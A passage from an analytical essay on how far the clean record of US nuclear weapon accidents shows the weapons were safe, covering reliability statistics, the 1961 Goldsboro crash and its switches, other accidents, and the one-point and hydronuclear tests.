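An accidental nuclear explosion is very different. A detonation at Goldsboro would have been a catastrophe for North Carolina, but well over 99 per cent of the world's population would have survived and could have recorded it. With Q at 0.99 and P still at one half, η is 1.005.

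The bias could be larger if the explosion had been mistaken for an attack and started a war. Suppose, pessimistically, that an accidental detonation had a one in ten chance of starting a war that left no observers. Q is then 0.9 and η about 1.06. If p were one in ten, 32 accidents would produce about three detonations, each of which might leave nobody to record it, so the likelihood ratio of 29 to 1 against "one in ten" would fall to about 21 to 1. It would fall to about 4 to 1 only if six in ten accidental detonations left no observers, and even a full nuclear war would probably have left some.

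Researchers also disagree about whether to make the correction. Ćirković's calculation takes the existence of observers as given. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), which is about life in the universe rather than weapons, proposes a rule that treats a world without observers as a possible outcome. If that rule were applied to accidents, the clean record would seem to keep its full weight as evidence. The choice matters a great deal for estimates of extinction risk but much less here, because the correction is modest even if one detonation in ten would have left no observers.

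### Long runs without failure

Engineers who certify software for reactors or aircraft face the same statistical problem. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that nobody can demonstrate extremely low failure rates by watching a system run without failing, because the running time needed is far too long. Forecasts based on a clean record show the same limit. With a uniform prior, if n trials have all succeeded, the chance that the next m will all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 32 accidents without a detonation, the chance that the next 32 will also pass without one is 33/65, or 51 per cent. In general, a clean record alone gives roughly even odds that the next equal number of trials will also be clean.

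Justifying better odds than that requires either a far longer record or some other reason for confidence. The uniform prior provides little such reason, and it may not even be cautious. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, argue that standard estimates are too optimistic when the data contain no failures. Statisticians often choose a convenient family of priors because they expect plentiful data to outweigh the choice, but data without failures cannot do so.

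One response to this is conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as being 90 per cent sure that p is below some value, and then search every prior that fits those beliefs for the one with the worst implications. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for forecasts of future performance. In one of its examples, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 successes in a row to be 99 per cent sure that the next 46 attempts will all succeed. If the assessor keeps only a few features of the uniform prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which features they keep.

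The same method works for weapon accidents. Take an assessor who is 90 per cent sure, on engineering grounds, that p is one in a million or less, and who has no idea about the other 10 per cent. Before any accidents, the worst possibility is that the 10 per cent belongs to weapons certain to detonate, so the next accident could have up to a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear yield. After n clean accidents, if the 10 per cent sits at some value x, the chance of a detonation next time is very nearly:

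0.1x(1 − x)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)ⁿ]

For n = 32, this is largest when x is about 3 per cent. Weapons that dangerous would still get through 32 accidents without a detonation more than a third of the time. The worst-case chance of a detonation in the next accident is 0.12 per cent, or about one in 830. With 14 accidents, it is about one in 370.

That describes the value of the record more fairly than either the bound or the likelihood ratio does. The 32 accidents without a detonation cut the worst-case probability about eighty-fold, because they make it hard to believe that the weapons detonate easily. That probability is still about 1,200 times the American standard, and most of the confidence comes from the 90 per cent the assessor started with. Salako and Muhammad call the method's conservatism relative, since it depends on which beliefs the assessor can justify, and they note that those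 beliefs strongly influence the answer at very high levels of reliability.

### Unlike accidents in one pool

The accidents involved different weapons, in different states, in fires, crashes and falls, but all of these calculations treat them as repeats of the same trial.

The bound on the average probability of detonation holds even if some accidents were more dangerous than others. For a given average p, a mix of safe and dangerous accidents is less likely to produce no detonations than a set of equally risky ones, so an average above 9 per cent is still hard to reconcile with zero detonations. But a low average can conceal a very dangerous accident. If one accident had a 50 per cent chance of detonation and the other 31 had none, there would be no detonations half the time, and the average would be only 1.6 per cent. The pooled figure therefore cannot rule out one or two such accidents.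 Judging whether Goldsboro was one requires examining what happened inside the bombs.

Weapons in the same accident may not be independent trials. The 14 accidents that could have caused an electrical detonation involved 30 weapons, and bombs on the same aircraft went through the same break-up and often the same fire. If the weapons' outcomes were independent, n is 30 and the bound is 9.5 per cent. If weapons in the same accident were certain to have the same outcome, n is 14 and the bound is 19 per cent. The correct bound is somewhere between these, but nobody knows where. Salako and Muhammad report that in their field even small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

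Design changes are even harder to account for. A Sandia National Laboratories briefing lists Goldsboro, Bunker Hill, Palomares and Thule as accidents that led to change, and once designers have altered a weapon, its predecessor's accidents are only indirect evidence about it. In software assessment, Salako and Muhammad explain, when a program fails and somebody repairs it, it is more cautious to keep the whole history and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start a fresh count, which would discard the failure. For weapons, a fresh count is more cautious, because the history contains no detonations and keeping it would only credit the new design with the old one's successes.

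For a weapon design that has never been in an accident, n is zero and the bound is 100 per cent. After one accident without a detonation, it is 95 per cent. When a design changes, the old bound still holds if engineers can show that the change could not have made the weapon more likely to detonate. They could hardly show that for the change to sealed pits, which removed the main protection the earlier weapons had. The argument is more plausible for later changes, but it depends on knowledge of the components and very little on the accident count.

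### Sandia's verdict

In October 1961, nine months after the Goldsboro accident, Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* called a statistical approach "more meaningful than it once was" because there were now many weapons and many exposures. It recommended a central file of accident and exposure data. The early accident data would have been sparse, because the services had no formal procedure for reporting accidents before 1958.

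Weaver reports that the safety department Sandia formed in 1968 came to the opposite view, that the accidents were too few for any meaningful estimate. By then, for example, accidents had exposed 23 weapons directly to fire, and none had detonated. The zero-event bound for 23 weapons is 12 per cent, and it applies only to fires like the ones those weapons were in. A hotter fire, or one that reached a different part of the weapon first, could melt the components in a different order.

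Stevens, who led the department, was at least as sceptical of calculations that did produce small numbers. Colleagues had been reviewing military fault trees, diagrams that combine the chances of individual component failures into an overall probability. The totals were often one in ten billion or less, and Stevens thought it clear that no accident database could ever support them. In late 1969 another Sandia engineer, Carl Carlson, circulated an analysis of what the operating history implied about the risk of a detonation. It started an argument but produced no accepted figure. Stevens and a counterpart at Sandia's Livermore site agreed not to include probabilities in their safety analyses. The National Security Archive quotes Stevens as later writing that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

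Tom Brumleve, the engineer who had worked on the study of accident environments, replied to Carlson and proposed collecting data on components instead of accidents, using the routine tests Sandia already ran on weapons from the stockpile. Components offer far larger samples. Darby uses the transistor as an example, because it has been tested so many times that ordinary statistics can support a very low failure probability. But Darby limits this to normal environments, and a switch that has worked thousands of times on a test bench may behave differently in burning jet fuel.

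## Which safeguards failed in the worst accidents

Investigators who recover a weapon after an accident can take it apart and see which components operated, which tells them much more than whether there was a nuclear yield. The most informative case is the crash near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 on airborne alert broke up with two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs aboard. One of the bombs went through nearly its whole firing sequence, and a single switch prevented a detonation. Other serious accidents tested different safeguards, or destroyed the weapons so thoroughly that nobody could tell what had happened in the circuits.

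### How a Mark 39 was meant to fire

The Goldsboro bombs each had a yield of about four megatons, and their fissile material was permanently sealed inside. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, reports that many people who read about the accident that year thought the bomb had no core, apparently because they had confused it with the one lost near Savannah in 1958. Older accounts may have added to the confusion. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* describes the bombs as "without nuclear capsule", which is literally true because a sealed-pit weapon has no separate capsule.

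In an attack, the pilot would first set a readiness switch, the T-380. The navigator could then use a control box, the T-249, to send a 28-volt signal that turned the ready/safe switch inside the bomb to "arm". The crew also had to pull safing pins from the bomb's arming rods with a lanyard that ran from the cockpit to the bomb bay.

As the bomb fell away from the aircraft, the arming rods pulled out. This set off a pulse generator, which fired a low-voltage battery and started a 42-second timer. A pressure switch closed once the bomb had fallen far enough. If the ready/safe switch was at "arm", current from the low-voltage battery could then flow through it and operate a high-voltage safing switch, which connected the X-unit to the high-voltage battery. When the timer ran out, it fired the high-voltage battery, which charged the X-unit. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch in the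 nose released the charge into the detonators.

The ready/safe switch in the bomb, which engineers called the MC-772, prevented a detonation at Goldsboro in 1961. It is easy to confuse with the T-249, the control box in the cockpit. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) names the T-249 as the switch that prevented the detonation, and the Archive named it again in 2022. A cockpit control can withhold the arming signal while the bomb is aboard, but it has no effect once the bomb has left the aircraft.

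### What happened inside the two bombs

H. D. Bickelman, a Sandia engineer, reached North Carolina with a team from the weapons laboratories on the night after the crash. Bickelman (1961) reports in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* that a tanker crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing during refuelling. The leak grew until the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes, and the pilot lost control while preparing to land. Five of the eight crew members survived. They said that both bombs were still aboard when they bailed out and that all the switches were in the safe position.

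The rules for airborne alert required the crew to lock the bomb rack, seal both cockpit controls at "safe" and leave the safing pins in. Fire had burned the navigator's compartment so badly that Bickelman could not check the controls. He inferred from the condition of the bombs that the controls had been at "safe", which fits the crew's account.

The bomb from the aft bay came free at about 9,000 feet and descended by parachute. A lanyard fastened in the pilot's compartment let the crew remove the bomb's safing pins without entering the bomb bay. As the aircraft broke up, the lanyard pulled the pins out. The holes around the pins were undamaged, so the pins had come out lengthways, much as if someone had pulled them on purpose.

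After that the bomb behaved as it would have in an attack. The pulse generator operated, both batteries fired, the pressure switch closed and the timer ran to the end. The bomb landed upright with its nose about 18 inches in the ground. R. N. Brodie, a Sandia engineer whose 1987 safety review Wellerstein quotes, wrote that the crush switch delivered the firing signal on impact. But the ready/safe switch was still at "safe", so the X-unit had no charge to release.

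The bomb from the forward bay came free later, and its parachute did not open, although its deployment mechanism had operated. Its safing pins had also come out. The timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds when the bomb hit the ground, so the high-voltage battery never fired. Bickelman estimated from the timer that the arming rods had come out at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. (An object falling from rest drops about 2,300 feet in 12 seconds, ignoring air resistance.) He cautioned that nobody knew how fast the bomb was already moving when the rods came out.

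When the diggers found this bomb's ready/safe switch, its indicator read "arm". Examination showed that the impact had wrecked the switch and separated its rotating parts from the contacts. Bickelman concluded that the contacts had never reached the armed position. The National Security Archive calls the bomb "virtually armed". This is misleading because the impact turned the indicator and broke the circuit at the same time. But the damage shows that a hard enough blow could move parts of the kind of switch that had kept the other bomb safe.

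| Safeguard | What it was meant to stop | Parachute bomb | Buried bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack lock | Release from the aircraft | Bomb tore free | Rack tore out of the aircraft |
| Cockpit controls | An arming signal that nobody intended | Probably at "safe" | Probably at "safe" |
| Safing pins | Start of the firing sequence | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Pressure switch | Arming before the bomb had fallen far enough | All contacts closed | Some contacts closed |
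| Timer | Charging of the X-unit while the aircraft was near | Ran its full 42 seconds | Ran 12 to 15 seconds |
| Ready/safe switch | Arming without the crew's signal | Stayed at "safe" | Indicator at "arm", contacts never closed |
| High-voltage safing switch | High voltage reaching the X-unit | Stayed at "safe" | Destroyed |
| One-point safety | Nuclear yield from an explosion at one point | Not tested | Not tested |

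### Whether the second bomb's explosive detonated

The buried bomb left a crater 5 feet deep and about 9 feet across, and people at the site first assumed that its high explosive had detonated. If it had, Goldsboro would also have tested one-point safety. Brodie wrote in 1987 that the explosive did detonate on impact, and Wellerstein repeats this. But the official summary, reprinted in Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011), states that "No explosion occurred".

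Bickelman is the better authority because he searched the site for signs of a detonation and then examined the recovered components. The weapon's parts were all inside the hole that the falling bomb had made, and the diggers found the primary about 20 feet down. A detonation of the explosive would have blown the primary apart. People at the site assumed before anyone had dug that the explosive had detonated, and Brodie may have picked up that assumption. Brodie's short account also differs from Bickelman's in that the breakup pulls the pin from only one of the bombs.

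### "Three of four"

In October 1969, Parker Jones, the head of a nuclear weapon safety department at Sandia, wrote the best-known assessment of the Goldsboro accident, a memo to correct a popular account of it. Jones counted four safety devices in the bomb, three of which had given no protection. The fourth was a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He concluded that the Mark 39 Mod 2 was not safe enough for airborne alert in the B-52.

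Later writers disagree about what happened to the other three devices. According to Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, Jones described two of them as "not effective in the air" and said a third failed during the fall. SW VandeCarr's Physics Forums thread, *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961*, includes a version in which one device was not effective in the air and the aircraft's breakup defeated two. Weaver writes that the breakup and fall damaged or activated three.

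In any of these versions, "three of four failed" makes the bomb sound more broken than it was. A device that was never meant to work in the air should not be counted as failing there. The pressure switch and the timer also worked as designed. They kept the bomb from arming until it had dropped clear of an aircraft, which helps in accidents such as a fall from a trailer, but they could not detect whether anyone had meant to drop it. Donnell lists among the lessons of Goldsboro that an accident may imitate the conditions of a real flight. The safing pins more clearly failed, because they were supposed to stay in place until the crew removed them.

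Other tallies use different units. Robert McNamara, who was Secretary of Defense at the time of the accident, said in 1983 that the bomb had completed six steps of a seven-step sequence, according to KVPR (2013). Michael Krepon wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019) that five of six safety devices failed, and he seems to mean the bomb that broke apart, which was the less dangerous of the two. A step in a firing sequence is not the same as a safety device, so six of seven and three of four can both describe the same bomb.

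A rebuttal posted in VandeCarr's thread credits three switches with keeping the parachute bomb safe: the ready/safe switch, the trajectory (pressure) switch and the high-voltage safing switch. Bickelman found all the contacts of the pressure switch closed, so it was no longer a barrier. The high-voltage safing switch was at "safe", but it would have closed if the ready/safe switch had been at "arm", because the current that moves it comes through that switch. Jones was therefore right that one independent barrier remained, whether or not there were four to begin with.

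### How strong the last switch was

At Goldsboro, the open contacts of the ready/safe switch blocked the current from a live battery. The switch also had to remain at "safe", but the design did little to keep it there, because any 28-volt supply that reached the right wire for long enough would turn it. The bomb stayed safe because no such supply reached the wire.

This safeguard had failed before. In a Sandia film about the accident, which Wellerstein transcribes, an engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents where the ready-safe switch was operated inadvertently". Weaver recounts that Jones also knew of several weapons that had flown with the switch at "arm" because of shorted wires or human error. Brodie concluded that the parachute bomb would have produced a nuclear detonation if its switch had moved to "arm" before the aircraft broke up.

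The thirty-odd incidents show that the danger was real, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many flights they came from. If bombers had made 100,000 flights with a bomb aboard (an invented figure), a switch would have been turned by mistake on about 0.03% of them. If they had made only 1,000, it would be about 3%. Unnoticed incidents would raise the rate, and incidents that the crew quickly corrected would matter less.

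Even a good estimate of that rate would leave out the chance that the breakup itself turned a switch that was at "safe" when the trouble began. The arming wire could be tens of feet long, and Brodie doubted that anyone could show that 28 volts would never reach it in a severe accident. Jones thought a short circuit to an arming line during a mid-air breakup was credible. Weaver notes that a short inside the weapon could also turn such a switch, and at Goldsboro the bomb's own low-voltage battery was running during the descent.

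According to the rebuttal in VandeCarr's thread, however, the switch needed a specific voltage and current for a specific time, so a brief spark between two torn wires might not have been enough. The rebuttal also cites the requirement that two crew members in separate positions complete at least 19 steps before they could pre-arm and drop a bomb. That is a good reason to doubt that a careless crew would have armed the bomb, but the steps would not have prevented a short circuit further down the wire.

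In January 1963, McNamara told a meeting of officials that a nuclear explosion had been avoided in crashes in North Carolina and Texas through "literally the failure of two wires to cross". This fairly describes what happened to the parachute bomb at Goldsboro, but we can't tell from it, or from the two bombs, how likely the wires were to cross. Even if we count both ready/safe switches as fully tested, no failures in two switches gives a zero-event bound of 78 per cent on the probability that a switch fails.

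Sandia already had an improvement, Alt 197, which had been approved a year before the crash but not yet made to these bombs. It installed a new ready/safe switch that also stopped the low-voltage battery from firing while the switch was at "safe". According to the National Security Archive's summary, a second Sandia report from February 1961, by J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, recommended making the change quickly to all bombs of this family on airborne alert. Seven weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, with two modified Mark 39s. Both ready/safe switches stayed at "safe", but the low-voltage battery in one bomb fired anyway. The Defense Atomic Support Agency thought a short circuit in a cable had probably let the starting pulse bypass the new switch. The bomb did not come as close to detonating as the one at Goldsboro, but Jones later worried about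 this kind of fault.

### Five other accidents

**Dyess, 1958.** A B-47 caught fire while taking off from Dyess Air Force Base in Texas on 4 November 1958. According to Schlosser, as quoted by Wellerstein, the pilot noticed the fire at about 200 feet, turned away from a populated area and ordered the crew out. Three of the four escaped. The bomb was an earlier model of the Mark 39, and its explosive detonated without a nuclear yield.

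Schlosser identifies this as the Texas crash that McNamara mentioned, but McNamara's description of two wires doesn't fit it well. The explosive didn't need the firing circuit to go off, so Dyess tested one-point safety, while Goldsboro tested the arming circuit in nearly the same bomb. The Dyess bomb passed, but an explosion starting at a different point might have compressed the core differently.

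**South Dakota, 1964.** On 5 December, two airmen were investigating a security alarm at a Minuteman silo near Ellsworth Air Force Base. They removed and replaced a fuse to check a relay, and the third time, a retrorocket on the missile fired. The explosion knocked off the re-entry vehicle, which fell about 75 feet with its warhead inside.

The warhead was set to "safe", and the fall tore away its power supplies, so the accident did not test whether its switches could block a live current. The unit that controlled arming and firing broke loose and landed about six feet away. The leader of the bomb disposal team was certain the high explosive had broken up. N. D. Benedict, an expert from the laboratory that designed the warhead, doubted it, and X-rays later showed no cracks in the explosive and no deformation of the pit. Because the explosive survived the long fall without detonating, the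 accident did not test one-point safety either.

Petersen was at least as concerned about the recovery. Stray electrical currents might have run through the ground at the site, so Petersen wanted the warhead electrically isolated as it was lifted. The rocket engineers then worried that a nylon cargo net would build up static electricity in the cold, dry air. They settled on a high-resistance cable, which could drain a charge slowly. Petersen concluded that a bad recovery procedure might have left the warhead in a more dangerous state, even if it had not caused a detonation. The Air Force had been ready to recover the warhead without the laboratories and never asked for their help.

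Weaver and the Department of Defense agree that the explosive in two of the four bombs detonated in the 1966 Palomares accident. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. The third bomb came down on land without its explosive detonating, and searchers recovered the fourth from the sea on 7 April.

The two detonations tested one-point safety, and neither bomb produced a nuclear yield, though an earlier redesign may have made the bombs safer. The detonations are weak evidence about the arming circuits, since an explosion destroys many of the parts an investigator would need. They do rule out the possibility that the firing circuits set off all the detonators together, as they would in an attack, because that would probably have produced a large nuclear yield.

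**Thule, 1968.** A B-52 crashed on the ice about seven miles from the runway at Thule, Greenland, and all four of its bombs burned. Workers shipped about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris to the United States. If the explosive in the bombs detonated, which was The Defense Monitor's view, the accident tested one-point safety up to four times. If it only burned, the accident tested how the explosive and the circuits behaved in fire.

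Donnell writes that early safety claims rested on untested assumptions, for example that soldered joints would come apart and that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud. But some short circuits could cause further faults that made a weapon more dangerous. The absence of a nuclear yield at Thule does not show whether the circuits failed harmlessly or came close to firing.

**Damascus, 1980.** The nine-pound socket dropped in the Titan II silo in Arkansas fell 70 or 80 feet before it hit the missile. When the fuel exploded eight and a half hours later, it threw the 740-ton silo cover 200 feet into the air, and the nine-megaton warhead landed about 100 feet from the entry gate. Krepon wrote in Arms Control Wonk, "Somehow, its safety features worked." The intact warhead is good evidence that its explosive could survive a severe blast. To know whether the electrical safeguards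 worked, we would also need to know that the accident had tested them, for example by putting a voltage across an open switch. Unlike the fall at Goldsboro, the accident did not reproduce the conditions of a real attack, because the missile had not flown.

We know more about Goldsboro than about any other accident partly because one of the bombs landed almost undamaged. In a worse crash, the same firing sequence could have run just as far before fire destroyed the evidence. Another accident may therefore have come closer to a nuclear detonation, even though Goldsboro has the most alarming reconstruction.

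### Counting the safeguards that remained

In the table, a safeguard counts as defeated if it no longer blocked a detonation, even if it had worked as designed. The stability of the high explosive counts as a safeguard because an explosive that does not detonate cannot compress the core.

| Accident | Main barrier tested | Defeated | Held | Untested or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, parachute bomb | Arming circuit | Rack lock, safing pins, pressure switch, timer | Ready/safe switch | One-point safety |
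| Goldsboro, buried bomb | Arming circuit, in part | Rack lock, safing pins | Ready/safe contacts; timer did not finish | One-point safety |
| Dyess | One-point safety | Stability of the explosive | One-point safety | Arming circuit |
| South Dakota silo | Neither | Attachment to the missile | Stability of the explosive | Arming circuit under power, one-point safety |
| Palomares | One-point safety, in two bombs | Stability of the explosive in two bombs | One-point safety in two bombs | Most of the arming circuit |
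| Thule | Possibly one-point safety | Stability of the explosive, by fire or detonation | No nuclear yield, by whatever means | Arming circuit |
| Damascus | Neither, as far as is known | Protection of the silo and missile | Stability of the explosive | Arming circuit, one-point safety |

The number of safeguards left after an accident is a poor measure of danger unless we know how strong each one was. The parachute bomb at Goldsboro ranks first by that measure, but it may not have been the most likely to detonate. Suppose one bomb has a single safeguard left, which fails once in 1,000 accidents, and another has three, each of which fails once in five. If the three fail independently, all of them will fail once in 125 accidents, so the bomb with three safeguards is eight times as likely to detonate as the bomb with one. If a single short circuit can defeat all three, the chance could be as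 high as one in five.

For a Mark 39 in a mid-air breakup, the chance of a detonation by the electrical route was roughly:

chance that the pins come out × chance that the sequence then finishes × chance that the ready/safe switch is at "arm"

The pins came out of both bombs at Goldsboro, and the sequence finished in one of them. These are tiny samples, but they suggest that the chances of the pins coming out and of the sequence then finishing were both large. Almost all of the protection therefore had to come from a low chance that the switch was at "arm". The wreckage would look the same whether that chance was one in 10,000 or one in ten. At one in 10,000, the parachute bomb was quite safe even with every other safeguard gone, but at one in ten, North Carolina had a very narrow escape.

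Military planners had made the same mistake in the opposite direction, by taking comfort from the number of safeguards a weapon started with. According to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 1958 that safety controls had reduced the risk of an accidental detonation to a "negligible factor". These controls included "four separate control mechanisms" needed to detonate a sealed-pit weapon. At Goldsboro, one structural failure led to a fall that closed the parachute bomb's pressure switch, ran its timer and fired both its batteries, so safeguards that looked separate on a circuit diagram failed together.

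## What deliberate tests found in weapons with a clean record

From the mid-1950s, American laboratories set off, burned and crushed nuclear weapons and their components to see what an accident might do to them. They found serious defects in weapons already in service. There were no accidental nuclear detonations during this period, and the accidents that did happen gave little or no warning of most of the defects. In 1959 the safety of four recently deployed systems came into doubt. In 1974 Sandia concluded that every type of aircraft-delivered weapon in the stockpile had safety shortcomings.

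### The one-point tests of 1955 to 1958

In the 1950s nobody could reliably calculate whether a sealed-pit weapon was one-point safe, because computers and physical models were too crude. Designers had to build a device, set off its explosive at one point and measure the result. Thorn and Westervelt write that a safe design gave almost no nuclear yield, but an unsafe one might yield the equivalent of tons of high explosive. According to the reference website Nuclear Weapon Archive, a fission yield of only a few tons can produce lethal radiation several hundred metres away.

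The United States carried out 33 safety experiments between November 1955 and October 1958, nearly all of them in Nevada. Fourteen took place by March 1958. The technical report *Safety experiments November 1955* describes their purpose as finding out whether accidents in storage or transport could cause fission. Most of the others took place in quick succession just before a moratorium on testing. The Defense Nuclear Agency counts 18 safety experiments among the 37 events of Operation Hardtack II, which ran from 12 September to 30 October 1958. Ten of the 33 experiments had no measurable yield. The largest yield was 500 tons, from Coulomb-C on 9 December 1957.

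These results do not mean that the weapons in service had a failure rate of 23 in 33. Many of the devices were prototypes. All four tests in the series that included Coulomb-C, for example, used designs still under development. Three tested devices that the laboratories planned to fire in 1958, and the fourth tested an experimental warhead for an artillery shell. Some of the yields were also very small, and two of those four tests gave less than one ton. One of the 33 experiments was meant to study how plutonium spreads, not to test one-point safety.

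Some designs that failed in Nevada never entered service in that form, because a bad result could send designers back for many more development tests. The failure rate among deployed weapons was therefore probably lower than in the tests. But a weapon that passed might still have failed if the explosion had begun somewhere other than the point the testers chose.

Nuclear Weapon Archive calls Coulomb-C's 500-ton yield "astonishing", but elsewhere describes the shot as a deliberate overtest, meant to produce a nuclear yield and so set an upper limit. Both descriptions could be right if the designers wanted a yield but got a much bigger one than they had planned. A yield in an overtest doesn't mean that the normal weapon was unsafe. One of the four devices in the 1955–56 series is a better example of a failure, because it yielded some tens of tons when the aim was zero.

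### Where the explosion starts

The moratorium began on 31 October 1958, and designers at Los Alamos used the pause to re-examine results from the last safety tests. Some designs had seemed safe and others had not, and nobody understood why. In June 1959 two of the designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that whether a design was safe seemed to depend critically on the exact point where the explosive began to detonate.

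This explained some of the failed tests but also cast doubt on the successful ones. A design that had passed when the explosion started at one spot might fail if it started at another, and a crash or fire could start it anywhere. Osborne and Sayer warned that several systems in the stockpile, or about to enter it, "may not be one-point safe". Four systems that had become operational in 1958 were now in question. The military halted production in some cases and severely limited how crews could handle the weapons.

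The accident record was unlikely to expose this problem. By June 1959 it contained only one probable detonation of the explosive in a sealed-pit weapon, at Dyess in November 1958. Thorn and Westervelt don't name the four systems, so the Dyess bomb may not have been one of them. If a detonation starting at one in ten of the possible points on a weapon would have given a nuclear yield, an invented figure, a single accident would have had a 90 per cent chance of missing all of those points. Even seven detonations, the most that the whole official list could contain for sealed-pit weapons, would have had about a 48 per cent chance of missing them.

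An investigator would also have had trouble finding the defect in the wreckage, because the fragments left after a bomb's explosive detonates don't readily show what would have happened if the detonation had started a few inches away.

### The hydronuclear experiments

Los Alamos could redesign the suspect weapons or fit them with mechanical safety devices. The devices were undesirable and in some important cases not feasible, and a redesign seemed to need nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out. In August 1959 the laboratory therefore proposed a series of hydronuclear experiments. These used a weapon's chemical explosive, usually in its normal arrangement, but with far too little fissile material for a nuclear explosion in the usual sense.

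Each series began with so little fissile material that no nuclear reaction could occur. The experimenters added a little more with each shot until they detected the start of a multiplying reaction, and they stopped below an agreed limit on the energy released. From these results they could estimate how the complete weapon would behave. This required extrapolating from a reduced core to a full one, but the measurements came from real explosive compressing real fissile material.

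The proposal was politically delicate because the United States had promised not to test. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, wanted to be sure that President Eisenhower understood what the experiments involved. Eisenhower approved them at the end of December 1959, on the basis that they were not nuclear weapon tests under the moratorium and that none would release more energy than a pound of high explosive.

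The first shot took place on 12 January 1960, in a hole at a remote site at Los Alamos, and eight more followed within a month. In a second series on the same weapon, the team set off the explosive at a different point, the variable Osborne and Sayer had identified. They then moved on to another weapon in the stockpile. By 1 April they had answered the most urgent questions, and no shot had released more than about a thousandth of a pound of fission energy, roughly a billionth of the yield of Coulomb-C.

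Los Alamos carried out 35 hydronuclear experiments, and the Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. Some of them measured how fissile materials behave under pressure rather than testing safety. The largest release in the Los Alamos series was four-tenths of a pound, in June 1961.

The experiments confirmed a problem. For the weapon in the first series, the laboratory identified a safer version, and the military could refit the existing stockpile with it. This was possible only because Los Alamos had tested the safer version at full yield before the moratorium, which Thorn and Westervelt attributed to "good fortune". Another system, which was about to enter production, gave "notably discouraging results". The laboratory could specify a one-point-safe design for it but did not know whether that design would work as a weapon, so the system had to wait until well after nuclear testing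 resumed in late 1961.

Luck played some part in the repair but not in the discovery. Los Alamos found the defect by reanalysing old tests and confirmed it with new ones before any accident revealed it. Still, the affected weapon had been in service for more than a year before the first hydronuclear shot, and for part of that time nobody knew of any reason to handle it differently.

### The thousandfold estimate for Palomares

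The refitted weapon was the type that fell on Palomares in 1966. Thorn and Westervelt write that, without the refit, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion there "would have been more than a thousand times greater".

If they are right, this is the best single piece of evidence that engineering prevented an accidental nuclear detonation. Most arguments for the safeguards are inferences from the fact that no such detonation has happened. Here, engineers predicted a particular failure and changed the weapon to prevent it. The change was then tested in a crash, when the bombs' explosive detonated from unplanned points.

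But Thorn and Westervelt published no calculation, and the details of the experiments stayed classified, so outsiders could not check the figure. One guess is that they compared an estimate of how many starting points were dangerous in the old design with the one-in-a-million limit for the new one. They also mention only one bomb whose explosive detonated at Palomares, although the Department of Defense counts two.

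They also had an interest in the answer, because both worked at Los Alamos, which had designed the weapon, run the experiments and built much of its expertise on nuclear testing. Their main lesson was that a country relying on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble during a testing moratorium or prohibition". A large benefit from the hydronuclear programme supported that lesson, and a test ban was still under political debate in 1987.

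On the other hand, much of their account is embarrassing to the laboratory, which had put weapons into service believing they were safe before its own designers found that they might not be. The dates, the memo and the halt in production also don't depend on the thousandfold figure. There is good reason to believe that the change made the bombs safer, but much less to support any particular estimate of how much.

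Even if we accept the figure, it is only a ratio, so it doesn't tell us how likely an explosion was. The table below uses three possible probabilities for the refitted bomb, multiplies each by exactly 1,000, and assumes that the two bombs whose explosive detonated were independent.

| Chance of a nuclear yield, refitted bomb | Same chance without the refit | Chance that two unrefitted bombs give no nuclear yield |
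|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 81% |

In all three cases, Palomares would probably have ended without a nuclear explosion even if Los Alamos had never found the defect. The official record would be the same, and people would have cited the accident as further proof that the bombs were safe. The refit may have removed more than 99.9 per cent of the risk, but nobody could have learned that by counting detonations.

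The estimate also covers only the risk of a nuclear yield when an accident sets off a bomb's explosive directly. The refit did nothing to stop a short circuit from arming a bomb, and the laboratories were slower to test that danger properly.

### Burned circuit boards

Sandia's safety department, set up in 1968, began testing how fires and crashes affected the electrical parts that were supposed to keep a weapon safe. The results shocked even the engineers, according to Weaver. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Circuit boards could melt and form new connections, and an impact or a stray electrical signal could force a switch closed. Donnell adds that these faults could let electricity already on the weapon reach the circuits that charge it for firing.

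Unlike a high failure rate, this finding meant that engineers could no longer assume the parts would fail harmlessly. A hotter fire would make a weapon safer if heat always broke connections, but if heat sometimes creates them, an engineer can't work out the result for every possible fire.

Sandia kept a collection of the damaged parts, some from its own tests and others from real accidents, in a secluded area of one of its buildings. Stan Spray, an engineer, used them in a talk known as the "Burned-Board Briefing", which Stevens estimates about 5,000 people had heard by 1990.

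The boards were good evidence that dangerous faults were possible, but poor evidence of how often they would happen. The exhibit was meant to persuade visitors, so it featured striking failures. To fire a weapon, a short circuit in a burned board also has to deliver enough power to the right place at the right time. Someone who had seen the boards could still reasonably put the chance of a detonation in a fire at one in 10,000, but could no longer reasonably assume that a fire would make the weapon safe.

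### The Fowler letter

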